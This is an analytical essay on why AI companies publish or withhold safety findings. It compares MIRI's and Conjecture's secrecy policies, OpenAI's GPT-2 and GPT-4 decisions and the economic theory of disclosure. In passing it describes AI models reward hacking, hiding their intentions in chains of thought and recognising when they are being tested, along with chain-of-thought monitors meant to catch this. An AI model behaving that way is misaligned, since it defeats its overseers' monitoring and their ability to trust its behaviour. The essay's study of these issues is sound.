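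The researchers found their twelve participants through their own contacts, so the sample does not represent the whole industry. All twelve gave a Western view, and the researchers did not watch them at work to check their accounts. Still, the finding is plausible, and it applies fairly well to the raw material of AI safety. A safety test transcript, like a crash recording, shows what the company looks for and where its product fails.

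The comparison is weaker for conclusions. The interviewees were worried about sharing recordings and labels, but a company could say how often and in what circumstances its cars crash without handing over either. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies build shared simulators containing crash-prone situations. Each company could then contribute what it had learned about dangerous roads without exposing its driving system.

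According to the LessWrong post, self-driving companies have to demonstrate safety before they can put their cars into service, whereas AI companies can release a chatbot without doing so first. Safety knowledge is therefore a larger part of what a self-driving company sells. AI companies have less to lose by sharing theirs today, but this will change if customers or regulators start to demand proof of safety.

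### Safety methods that improve the product

Training from human feedback is the best-known safety method that turned out to be worth a lot of money. People compare a model's answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The method was meant to make AI do what people want even when nobody can write a rule for it, but the profits from chatbots trained this way paid for more capabilities research.

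This method uses the same procedure to protect users and to please them, so a company cannot publish how it does one without revealing how it does the other. It can publish the general idea and keep secret the ratings it paid for. It can also report the results of the training, such as how often the model still produces abuse.

Scalable oversight raises the same difficulty. It means supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for people to check unaided, such as by having one model look for errors in another's work. A commenter on the LessWrong post believed that it made up a large share of companies' safety research, and that companies would not want to publish it by default because it was too useful for improving capabilities.

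Developers often train a model by scoring its attempts at a task, and the model learns the wrong lesson when a bad attempt gets a good score. Suppose Tarn's reviewers catch 60% of the faults in long computer programs, and a new way of checking raises this to 90%. The model would then get less credit for programs that only look right, so it would cheat less and become a better programmer. A rival who learned the technique would get both benefits. Tarn could keep the technique secret but still publish the two percentages and let an outside evaluator confirm them.

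Safety research that seems easy to publish can still help people it was not written for. Anthropic's chief executive has said that interpretability had no commercial value for years and that the company published all of its work on it. In 2023, researchers at Stanford presented Hyena, a model design intended to handle much longer texts with far less computation than the standard one. They drew on several of Anthropic's published interpretability results and wrote that progress in the field had made their work possible.

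Anthropic did not necessarily lose anything. The Stanford researchers were academics, and their thanks do not show how much longer the work would have taken without the help. But the example does suggest that some interpretability findings are more useful to designers than others. An explanation of how models in general recall something from earlier in a text may point towards a better design, while the discovery that one particular model can recognise when it is being tested is important for the public to know but much less useful to a designer.

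### Raw chains of thought and copying by distillation

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. Rivals want the same text for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's output.

When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it decided to hide the model's raw chain of thought from customers. Willison quotes its reasons in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain for signs of trouble, so it could not train the model to keep its thoughts within company policy, and it did not want customers to read thoughts that broke the policy. It also listed user experience and "competitive advantage". Willison, who was unhappy with the decision,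 took "competitive advantage" to mean preventing others from training their models on reasoning in which OpenAI had invested. OpenAI conceded that hiding the chains had disadvantages, and it showed customers a summary written by the model.

Few companies have stated a safety reason and a commercial reason together so plainly. Both are reasons to keep the raw chains of thought from customers, but neither would stop OpenAI from showing them to an evaluator who promised confidentiality. The commercial reason weakens once competitors have better models, because nobody gains much by copying an old one, though its unfiltered thoughts may be just as offensive. If a company released the raw chains of thought of its retired models, that would suggest that copying had been its main concern.

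Companies have good cause to worry about copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to improve their own models. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate in itself and that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), an editor at Fortune, placed the accusation within a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

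*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a summary of Anthropic's evidence, breaks the total down by company. DeepSeek had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude and sought reasoning and chain-of-thought data. Moonshot had more than 3.4 million and MiniMax more than 13 million, and both were mostly interested in how Claude writes code and uses tools.

If those figures are right, DeepSeek accounted for only about one exchange in a hundred. The count doesn't show which exchanges were most valuable, but most of the alleged copying seems to have relied on what Claude does for any paying customer. Hiding the chain of thought therefore makes a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying.

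A company could publish a dozen excerpts as evidence while giving rivals almost no help, because training a model takes a great many examples. Even one excerpt can show a reader what a plan to cheat looks like. Readers would not know whether the excerpts were typical, but an outside evaluator who had searched the full set could tell them.

### Describing a model and improving one

Whether a company can publish a safety finding without revealing commercial secrets depends less on the finding's field than on whether it describes a model or explains how to make a better one. A filter's failure rate, an incident report and the share of faults that reviewers missed all describe a model. Publishing them poses little risk to commercial secrets, because a rival learns little from them except where the company is weak. They are also the findings that a company is most tempted to hide out of embarrassment.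 When a company withholds one of them and cites commercial secrecy, outsiders should ask what exactly a rival could do with it.

The safety value of methods that make a model behave better usually can't be separated from their commercial value, at least where customers pay for the better behaviour. Examples include training from human feedback, much of scalable oversight, and Tarn's method for stopping its model from cheating. If an evaluator confirms that the method works, Tarn can keep it secret and still deserve to be believed about its own model, but every other company's model will go on cheating.

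Transcripts and raw chains of thought mix both kinds of information, so the company has to show everything to an evaluator and only samples or totals to the public. But totals cover only what somebody thought to measure, so Ai2's case for full openness still applies to dangers that nobody has tested for.

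## How organisations decide what to publish

When an organisation withholds some of its research, what it releases depends partly on the default, meaning what happens to a finding if nobody makes a decision about it. It also depends on who decides, what test they apply and whether anyone can reverse the decision later. Two small safety organisations, MIRI and Conjecture, have published detailed accounts of their procedures. The frontier companies have explained some individual decisions, but much of what outsiders know about how they review papers comes from current and former staff, some of them unnamed.

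### Secrecy by default at MIRI

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers free online before peer review.

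MIRI's research was mostly conceptual. Its staff wanted to understand what it means to aim a very capable AI system at a goal, and to find a way of building such systems that would make them easier to understand than neural networks. They did not know whether this work would also help people who only wanted more capable AI. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, used two examples from mathematics to explain the problem. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It does not make computers faster, and MIRI would have wanted to spread a finding like that as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but machine learning researchers relied on it heavily to develop their field. A finding of that kind might hasten dangerous systems many years after publication,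 and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind a researcher had found.

This uncertainty also affected how people thought. MIRI's researchers noticed that they were shying away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely when MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing said would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about the consequences only if someone proposed to publish it. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, including those of Soares, who championed the policy.

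MIRI also had reasons for keeping results private that were unrelated to danger. Half-formed ideas take a long time to explain, and Soares thought few outsiders would get much from them. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but could not express it formally. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced hundreds of pages to a few equations. So when MIRI kept a result private, it did not necessarily think the result was dangerous.

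Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that its work was worth funding. He also expected that other groups working on the same problems would be unable to use its results. He still expected MIRI's research to go faster overall. MIRI could later publish a finding it had withheld, or share it only with a chosen group such as another closed safety team, although the longer it waited, the less time others would have to build on the result. The policy also allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, for example, joined on the understanding that his research would stay public by default.

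Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default, and MIRI warned that its published work was not representative of the rest. It later made policy and public communication its main priorities.

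Speculative research often fails even when it is done openly, so the failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake. But if the theory had a flaw, few people outside MIRI could have spotted it, and anyone who now wants to try something similar has little information to work from.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, wrote down its procedure in much more detail. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorted projects into three levels. Staff could share secret information only with people on a written list, private information only with particular groups (everyone at Conjecture, say, or another safety organisation), and public information with anyone. The policy covered only information that could speed up the development of AI as capable as people. It explicitly excluded information that would only damage Conjecture's reputation, so an employee could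 not properly cite the policy to withhold an embarrassing result.

Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 will do so is only 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. The calculation assumes that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely, which is doubtful, but it suggests why a large company can't rely on discretion. If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had a 99.9% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 0.5%. At least 200 people see the company's unredacted risk reports, and for a group of 200 the chance would be about 82%.

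When a project began at Conjecture, its leader chose the secrecy level together with the "infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy, who had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask for a new project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify any refusal. Conjecture wanted any project that could conceivably make AI more capable to start as secret.

Conjecture made it much easier to raise the level of secrecy than to lower it. An employee who wanted to make a project secret had to convince the coordinator and, in most cases, the project's leader. The coordinator and every project member had to agree before a secret project could become private. Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree before a private project could become public. Conjecture was considering several well-known safety researchers as outsiders, including Paul Christiano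 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but it left their names out of the shorter version of the policy on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022).

These lopsided rules make sense if publishing a dangerous finding is much worse than delaying a useful one, because nobody can take back a publication. But requiring unanimity lets the most cautious person decide. If six people judge independently and each favours release nine times out of ten, all six will favour release only about half the time.

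Conjecture also told its staff how to discuss its secrets. It asked them not to volunteer that they were keeping one, and it hoped that people with no need to know would not even learn how many secret projects there were. If somebody asked directly, employees were to admit that they were following a policy that hid some things and explain why, which Conjecture called "meta-honesty". At a conference, employees could say that the company had secret projects even if they worked on none, so the answer did not reveal who was involved. If a stranger brought up an idea close to a secret project, the employee could listen but not share related ideas in return.

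An outsider who asked could therefore learn that Conjecture withheld some research and that it feared speeding up AI, but not how much it withheld or whether the fear was reasonable in a given case. Conjecture published the policy partly so that people could shame it for breaking the rules, but they would have needed an insider's help to catch it. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior leaders, would lose their job. Leahy would judge whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case the next person in line would decide.

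### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-2 and GPT-4

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It did not give competition as a reason for publishing less.

The first prominent test of staged release was GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the gaps gave it time to analyse risks and benefits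 as the models got larger. OpenAI could not recall the versions it had already released, but it said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could still change its plans for the largest one.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI treated the small increase from the 774-million version to the full model as a reason to release the full model. The larger increase was between the two smaller versions, which were already public.

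Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, so about 50,000 out of a million fake messages would get past it. OpenAI released the detector to help other researchers, but conceded that it would also help people evade detection. However, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse in nine months. Other developers had released larger models since August, and outsiders had replicated GPT-2, so by November OpenAI was protecting very little by waiting.

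It is unclear whether OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model prevented any harm or whether there was little harm to prevent. Oren Etzioni, who then ran Ai2, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned whether it had needed so much fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, saw GPT-2 partly as practice. He thought AI researchers would one day need many precedents for handling high-stakes work, and OpenAI was setting one because none existed.

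OpenAI's chief executive now takes a similar view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the original worry "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing successively more capable systems so that society can adjust to each. Iterative deployment guides when to release a model, but it doesn't settle how much a company should publish about how it made the model. OpenAI had become far more secretive about that by 2023.

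When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it described the model's abilities, limitations and safety work at length in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It also said that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the standard design for language models) and that human feedback had shaped its answers. But it withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, how it assembled the data, and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

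The Charter had predicted that OpenAI would publish less for safety reasons, but not for competitive ones. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each reason, and safety explains some of the omissions better than others. Knowing the model's size would be of little use to a criminal, because such a model is very expensive to train. A rival company could use the figure to plan its own model, but that matters for safety only if the danger is a faster race. OpenAI had told people to expect the full GPT-2 within months, but it set no date for disclosing more about GPT-4. It did plan to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This arrangement resembles Conjecture's panel of trusted outsiders, except that OpenAI's advisers could not block a publication.

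### How the frontier companies review papers

The GPT-2 and GPT-4 decisions are well documented because OpenAI announced and explained them. When a company stops an employee from publishing a paper, it usually announces nothing, so outsiders depend on what the employee says afterwards.

The Charter also forecast that sharing safety and policy research would become more important, and several former employees think OpenAI has not lived up to this. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, left in October 2024 and said it had become "hard" to publish on all the topics important to him. In December 2025 WIRED reported similar complaints about economic research. Futurism's *Closed Book* recounts that the economic researcher Tom Cunningham had left, and that an economist who had worked with OpenAI anonymously alleged that the company increasingly published work that glorified its own technology.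 OpenAI denied suppressing research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, a spokesman told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

Both accounts could be true, since a company can do more research and become choosier about which results it releases. Gizmodo points out that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who is known for his skill at damage control. Lehane's role gives him an interest in how the team's results make the company look, but it does not show that he or anyone else stopped a paper. Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

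OpenAI may review safety papers differently from economic ones. Its former staff disagree about how freely safety researchers can publish, so the papers themselves are useful evidence. Some contain unwelcome news for the company. In 2025, OpenAI warned that training models not to show bad intentions in their chains of thought can teach them to hide those intentions. That paper described an unsolved problem, and a former policy researcher said papers about unsolved problems had become much harder to get approved. If reviewers do prefer papers that come with a solution, they are applying a poor test to safety research, because researchers often discover a danger well before anyone can fix it. In April 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. Publishing its rules for reviewing papers would be an obvious way to keep that promise.

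The main account of how Google DeepMind decides what to publish is an April 2025 Financial Times report, based largely on unnamed current and former researchers. They described tougher vetting, in which researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. The company also held back "strategic" papers about generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) for six months. One employee said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected developer time to fix the flaws. Google DeepMind said that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

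If the report is right, the embargo ends after six months, whereas secrecy at MIRI lasted until somebody decided to end it. Six months is long enough for much of a finding's commercial value to disappear. It may also be long enough for millions of people to use a model with a safety flaw that its maker has already studied. The embargo's effect on safety depends largely on how widely the company applies the word "strategic", and whether it would cover a paper that compares Gemini's safety unfavourably with a rival's.

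Anthropic has a written rule that it generally does not publish capabilities research, but its approach to safety papers is known mainly from its staff. A person who questioned one of its senior researchers in 2023 came away with the impression that the company generally leaned towards publishing but decided case by case, weighing the good a paper would do against the risk of helping people build more capable AI and the harm to Anthropic's business.

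The written rule is enough to decide the easy cases. For dual-use results, the staff's accounts don't make clear who would prevail if a research team wanted to publish and the company's commercial staff objected. Conjecture's policy specifies who would decide an equivalent dispute, including the order in which its leaders would step in for one another.

### Sharing with rivals through the Frontier Model Forum

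Companies can also tell their rivals about a danger without telling the public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced AI systems.

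Suppose Tarn discovers a prompt that defeats the safeguards on most companies' models. It can warn the other members in confidence, so they can change their filters before criminals read about it. Tarn's lawyers and publicists may also approve this more readily than a paper, since it avoids bad press. Sharing in confidence therefore works well when a company fears harm or embarrassment, but badly for a valuable training method, which Tarn wants to keep from those same members.

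The forum has not published the full agreement, so outsiders can't check what members have to share, how quickly they have to do it, or what happens to a member that doesn't share. The announcement alone doesn't show whether the forum has real power over its members or, like some industry bodies, exists mainly for good publicity. Developers outside the forum, including the leading Chinese ones, get no warning unless a member chooses to give them one separately. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs also tend to spread informally, although this probably helps researchers in San Francisco much more than those in Hangzhou.

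### One finding under three procedures

Imagine a monitoring program that watches a model's attempts at tasks during training and halts an attempt as soon as the model starts to cheat. Undetected cheating falls from 8 attempts in 100 to 4. Training also becomes 20% cheaper, because the developer no longer pays for the rest of a worthless attempt. MIRI's 2018 policy, Conjecture's 2022 policy and a typical frontier company's practice would probably handle this finding as follows:

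| | MIRI | Conjecture | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody makes a decision | It stays inside | It stays secret | The paper waits for approval |
| Who can release the method | MIRI, by an explicit decision | Every project member and the coordinator, then trusted outsiders | The research team and its reviewers |
| Does the public learn the 8 and the 4? | Probably not | No | Probably, in a system card |
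| If a rival discovers the same saving | It may reconsider | It still keeps quiet | It has less reason for secrecy |

At MIRI, someone who wanted to publish the method would have to point to a specific benefit, and there is a good one, since every developer that used it would miss half as much cheating. But MIRI was reluctant to publish even research that it only guessed might make AI more capable, and here the saving is already known. MIRI would most likely keep the method to itself or share it with a few closed safety groups.

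The case is even clearer at Conjecture, because its examples of hazardous information include any new technique for training networks faster, and making training cheaper is much the same. The project's members could agree in writing to tell more people about the fall from 8 to 4, but Conjecture treated such information as private, so they still could not publish it in a paper or on a public forum. They might try to release a harmless version that checks each attempt only after it has finished, which would catch just as much cheating but save nothing. But any competent engineer who read about it would soon think of checking earlier.

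A frontier company would use the method in its own models straight away. Unlike MIRI and Conjecture, it would have a commercial reason to publicise the result, because customers like to hear that a model cheats half as often. It is harder to predict whether the company would publish the method itself. Anthropic would have to weigh its habit of publishing safety research against its rule on capabilities research. Google DeepMind might hold the paper for six months. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's entire training method for reasons that would apply here too.

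All three might keep the same method secret, but they would respond differently to news. If a rival published a way to make the same saving, the company would lose most of its commercial reason for secrecy and could release its paper for the credit. Conjecture would stay silent, because it considered even its interest in a known technique for faster training hazardous, since other people might notice and start using the technique.

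If the monitor saved no money, MIRI would still keep it private until somebody made a case for release. Conjecture could make the project public from the first day. A frontier company would lose little by publishing except the researchers' time, though it might also face some embarrassment if the old figure of 8 in 100 was not already public.

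## What outsiders can infer from a company's silence

Suppose an AI company, Tarn, releases a model, and its system card contains nothing about whether the model can help someone break into computer networks. Tarn may never have tested for this, may have got a reassuring result but left it out because a rival could learn from the details, or may have got a bad result. Economists have studied omissions like this since about 1980, mostly by shops and publicly traded companies. Their theoretical models show when people can treat silence as an admission of a bad result and when they can learn little from it.

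### Why companies with good results speak up

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in each box. The seller can keep quiet or be vague but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If a box is labelled "at least six", buyers should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should expect an empty box. The seller therefore does best to print the exact number, even when selling to buyers who will never come back.

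*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any hidden facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by hiding nothing.

Suppose each AI company has a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally common. Outsiders learn the score of any company that publishes it, and they rate each silent company at the average score of all the silent ones. If every company is silent, that average is 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The companies still silent then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The average falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only a company that scores zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

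If outsiders assumed the worst about any AI company that stayed silent, companies would publish their safety records to avoid that suspicion, and governments would hardly need to require disclosure. But this process, called unravelling, requires that publishing costs nothing, that published claims are true, and that everyone knows the company has the information.

### When publishing has a cost

Smith, in the Stanford University notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, credits Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) with adding a cost of disclosure to the model. The cost may be the expense of producing and checking the information, or the damage a company suffers when competitors use it.

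A company now publishes only if its score minus the cost is higher than the value outsiders put on silence. At the cut-off, the two are equal. Every company below the cut-off stays silent, and because all scores from zero upwards are equally common, the average score of the silent companies is half the cut-off. Outsiders value silence at that average, so the cut-off minus the cost equals half the cut-off, and the cut-off is therefore twice the cost.

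At a cost of 10, the cut-off is 20 and outsiders value silent companies at 10. Only the worst fifth of companies stay silent, so outsiders learn a lot from silence. At a cost of 30, the cut-off is 60 and outsiders value silent companies at 30. Most companies now stay silent, and they range from very bad to fairly good. A company that scores 55 would be left with 25 after paying to publish, so it stays silent and outsiders value it at 30, the same as a company that scores 5. If the cost is 50 or more, no company publishes.

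Real trade secrets therefore give good performers a reason to stay silent, which makes it harder for outsiders to identify the poor ones. The company that scores 5 may have nothing worth stealing, but it benefits because better companies do. This makes premise 1, that what outsiders need overlaps little with what rivals could exploit, more important than it first appeared. If the overlap is small, companies give away little to rivals by publishing, and outsiders can draw conclusions about those that don't publish as well as those that do.

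A company also gains by exaggerating the cost of publishing. Suppose publishing costs 10, but outsiders believe it costs 30. They value silent companies at 30, so only companies above 40 publish. The silent companies average 20, so outsiders overvalue them by an average of 10 points.

Outsiders who judge costs correctly make no such mistake on average. The better companies' gains from publishing therefore equal the silent companies' losses, and the cost of publishing is a net loss. At a cost of 10, four companies in five publish, so the average company is 8 points worse off than if none had published. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. He adds that disclosure may still be better for society, because competitors can benefit from what they learn.

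The models also simplify by assuming that disclosure costs a firm the same whatever the result. In Smith's account of competing firms, disclosure perhaps depends most on whether good news for the firm is good or bad news for its competitors. A firm readily announces progress that will discourage its rivals, but it tends to keep quiet about news that would encourage them to expand, such as strong demand for a product they all make. Tarn would gladly publish a low jailbreak rate, which makes its rivals look worse. It would be less willing to announce that a cheap monitoring program had halved cheating, because rivals would start looking for one too.

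Sometimes a firm has reason to hide its best results as well as its worst. In a model by Wagenhofer (1990) that Smith describes, another party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so if the firm's news is very good. The firm may then disclose only moderate results. An AI company whose model is extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software might face a similar choice. Publishing the result would impress customers, but it might also prompt a government to restrict the model.

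### When nobody knows whether there is a result

Companies also withhold information that would be of no use to a competitor. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. One answer, which Smith explains in detail, is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

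*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces results that show high quality but stays silent about those that show low quality, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. AI companies get inconclusive results too, as Anthropic did when it tried to tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds.

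Suppose there are 200 companies and publishing is free. Half of them have no result to publish, and their true scores average 50. The other half have results spread evenly from 0 to 100. Companies that score above about 41 publish, and the 41 or so that score lower stay silent. Those 41 average about 21, so together with the 100 companies that have no result, they average about 41, and outsiders value every silent company at that score. A company that scores 41 therefore gains nothing by publishing, while one that scores 5 is valued 36 points above its true score if it stays silent. Companies with no result are also valued at 41, though their true scores average 50.

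Even slight doubt has a noticeable effect. If only one company in ten has no result, the cut-off is still about 24, and if it is one in a hundred, the cut-off is about 9. Doubt and cost together protect more companies than either would alone:

| Cost of publishing | Chance that a company has no result | Lowest score a company will publish | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
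| 10 | None | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | None | 60 | 30 |
| 0 | Even | 41 | 41 |
| 10 | Even | 52 | 42 |

Some research teams publish nothing because they are too busy, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which silent companies are hiding something. A policy of secrecy by default has a similar effect. When MIRI published nothing about a project, outsiders could infer almost nothing about how it had gone, because MIRI would usually have been silent either way.

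### Duties that change what silence means

A law that requires every company to run a certain test can make silence more informative without forcing anyone to reveal a trade secret, because outsiders then know that each company has a result. Suppose publishing a result costs a company 10, and there is an even chance that it has no result. Companies that score up to 52 then stay silent, and outsiders value a silent company at 42. If the law ensures that every company has a result and the cost of publishing stays the same, only companies that score below 20 stay silent, and outsiders value a silent company at 10.

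Requiring companies to admit that they are withholding something works in much the same way. A company with no result can say so, and outsiders value it at 50, but they compare a company that admits to withholding a result only with others that are hiding something. California's SB 53 takes this approach by requiring developers to describe what they redact from their published safety documents. A precedent in financial regulation is the American rule Regulation S-K, which, according to Smith, requires firms to disclose that they have certain technologies, but not the specifics.

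The effect of such a duty depends on its wording. If the law requires companies to publish their results but doesn't require them to test, a company may choose not to test. Before testing, it expects a score of 50 on average, and outsiders who know it has no result will also value it at 50. Since tests cost money, it has no reason to run one. The law also has to specify the test in some detail, or a company can comply by running a weak one.

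A company can create a similar duty for itself by promising, before it knows what it will find, to publish a report. If one of Anthropic's regular risk reports failed to appear, the company couldn't plausibly say it had nothing to report. A system card published weeks after its model's release is similarly suspicious, because everyone can see that the model exists and the card is due.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

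Nothing guarantees that an AI company's published claims are true. Grossman first considers claims that anyone can easily verify, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts them with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because it isn't clear what "best" means. "Our safest model yet" is the same kind of claim. "The filter stopped 97 of these 100 attacks" is easier to verify, but only someone with the attacks and access to the model can repeat the measurement. If nobody can, a bad company can publish a high score instead of staying silent. People then have to discount every published score, good companies gain less by publishing theirs, and unravelling may never start.

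Grossman offers warranties as a substitute when buyers can't verify quality. Buyers can't easily judge how well a factory built a car, but they can tell when it breaks down. If a seller won't promise full compensation for a breakdown, buyers should suspect that the car is bad. An AI company could likewise agree to pay for any harm its model causes, and people could draw conclusions from a refusal. This might work for harms such as a model deleting a customer's files. It works less well when the harm also depends on what users do, because Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. And no company could pay for the worst disasters, so a promise to cover them would be worth little.

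The models also depend on readers understanding what they read. Grossman's doctor might need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. Most people who open a long system card are in the patient's position. Dutta and Trueman (2002) examine a manager who can prove facts to investors but can't prove what the facts imply for the firm's value, and so doesn't know how investors will react. AI companies have the same problem. If Tarn reports that its model recognised one test in eight as a test, some readers will admire the candour and others will conclude that all the test results are worthless. A careful company may stay silent to avoid being misunderstood, which makes the silence of careless companies less suspicious.

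The length and difficulty of a system card don't show whether the company is hiding something. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* presents a model in which markets may react better to complex releases than to simple ones, although the usual view is that managers complicate bad news.

The most serious problem with inferring anything from silence may be that safety isn't a single number. In one version of Milgrom's model, a salesman knows many facts about a product, but the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer, knowing this, concludes that every other fact is no better than the worst one reported.

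That conclusion is correct but often too weak to be useful. Suppose Tarn runs 20 safety tests, and journalists have room to report three scores. Tarn gives them 95, 92 and 90. A sceptical reader can infer that the other 17 scores are all 90 or lower. If scores are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 100, the reader should expect those 17 to average 45. But the reader can't tell whether the other tests all scored 85 or all scored 10.

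Milgrom also acknowledges that the main result assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reader of a system card can't do that, though someone with access to the company's internal records might. This is a large part of why premise 3 covers withheld material as well as published claims.

Finally, the models assume that the people who receive the information reward the company for good news. Grossman's buyers pay more for more apples because they will eat them, but much of an AI model's safety protects people who aren't its customers. If customers therefore pay only a fifth as much for each point of safety, a cost of 10 deters the company as much as a cost of 50 did before, and nobody publishes. Lawmakers, insurers or employees may care about strangers more than customers do, but a company will publish for their sake only if they can reward or punish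 it.

### Whether people draw the inference

Even where the assumptions hold, people have to notice that something is missing and draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to reveal it to the other, the receiver, who then had to act. They also asked both players what they believed.

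Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average.

Suppose in the model that publishing is free and everyone knows that each company has a result, but a quarter of readers are naive and value a silent company at 50, as if silence meant nothing. The other readers reason correctly, and a company cares about its average value across all readers. The cut-off below which companies stay silent then rises from 0 to 20, which protects bad companies as much as a publishing cost of 10 does. If half the readers are naive, it rises to about 33.

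A laboratory game is much simpler than a system card, and the players knew there was something to reveal. People who read about AI safety may be more suspicious than the receivers were, especially if they follow the subject professionally. But they seldom get feedback. Someone who thinks well of Tarn despite a missing test result may never learn what the result was, or may learn it years later from a lawsuit. Outsiders would probably judge silence better if companies regularly released results they had once withheld.

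Evidence from listed companies partly fits the models. Smith cites studies finding that firms often redact contracts they must file with the regulator, and that managers sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and times when they speak to investors. In such cases the firm clearly has the information, so he thinks the cost of disclosure is the more likely explanation for its silence. But managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear that investors will sue them for keeping quiet. The basic models leave out both motives because they assume managers care only about today's share price. An AI company that expects to release many more AI models has similar reasons to look further ahead.

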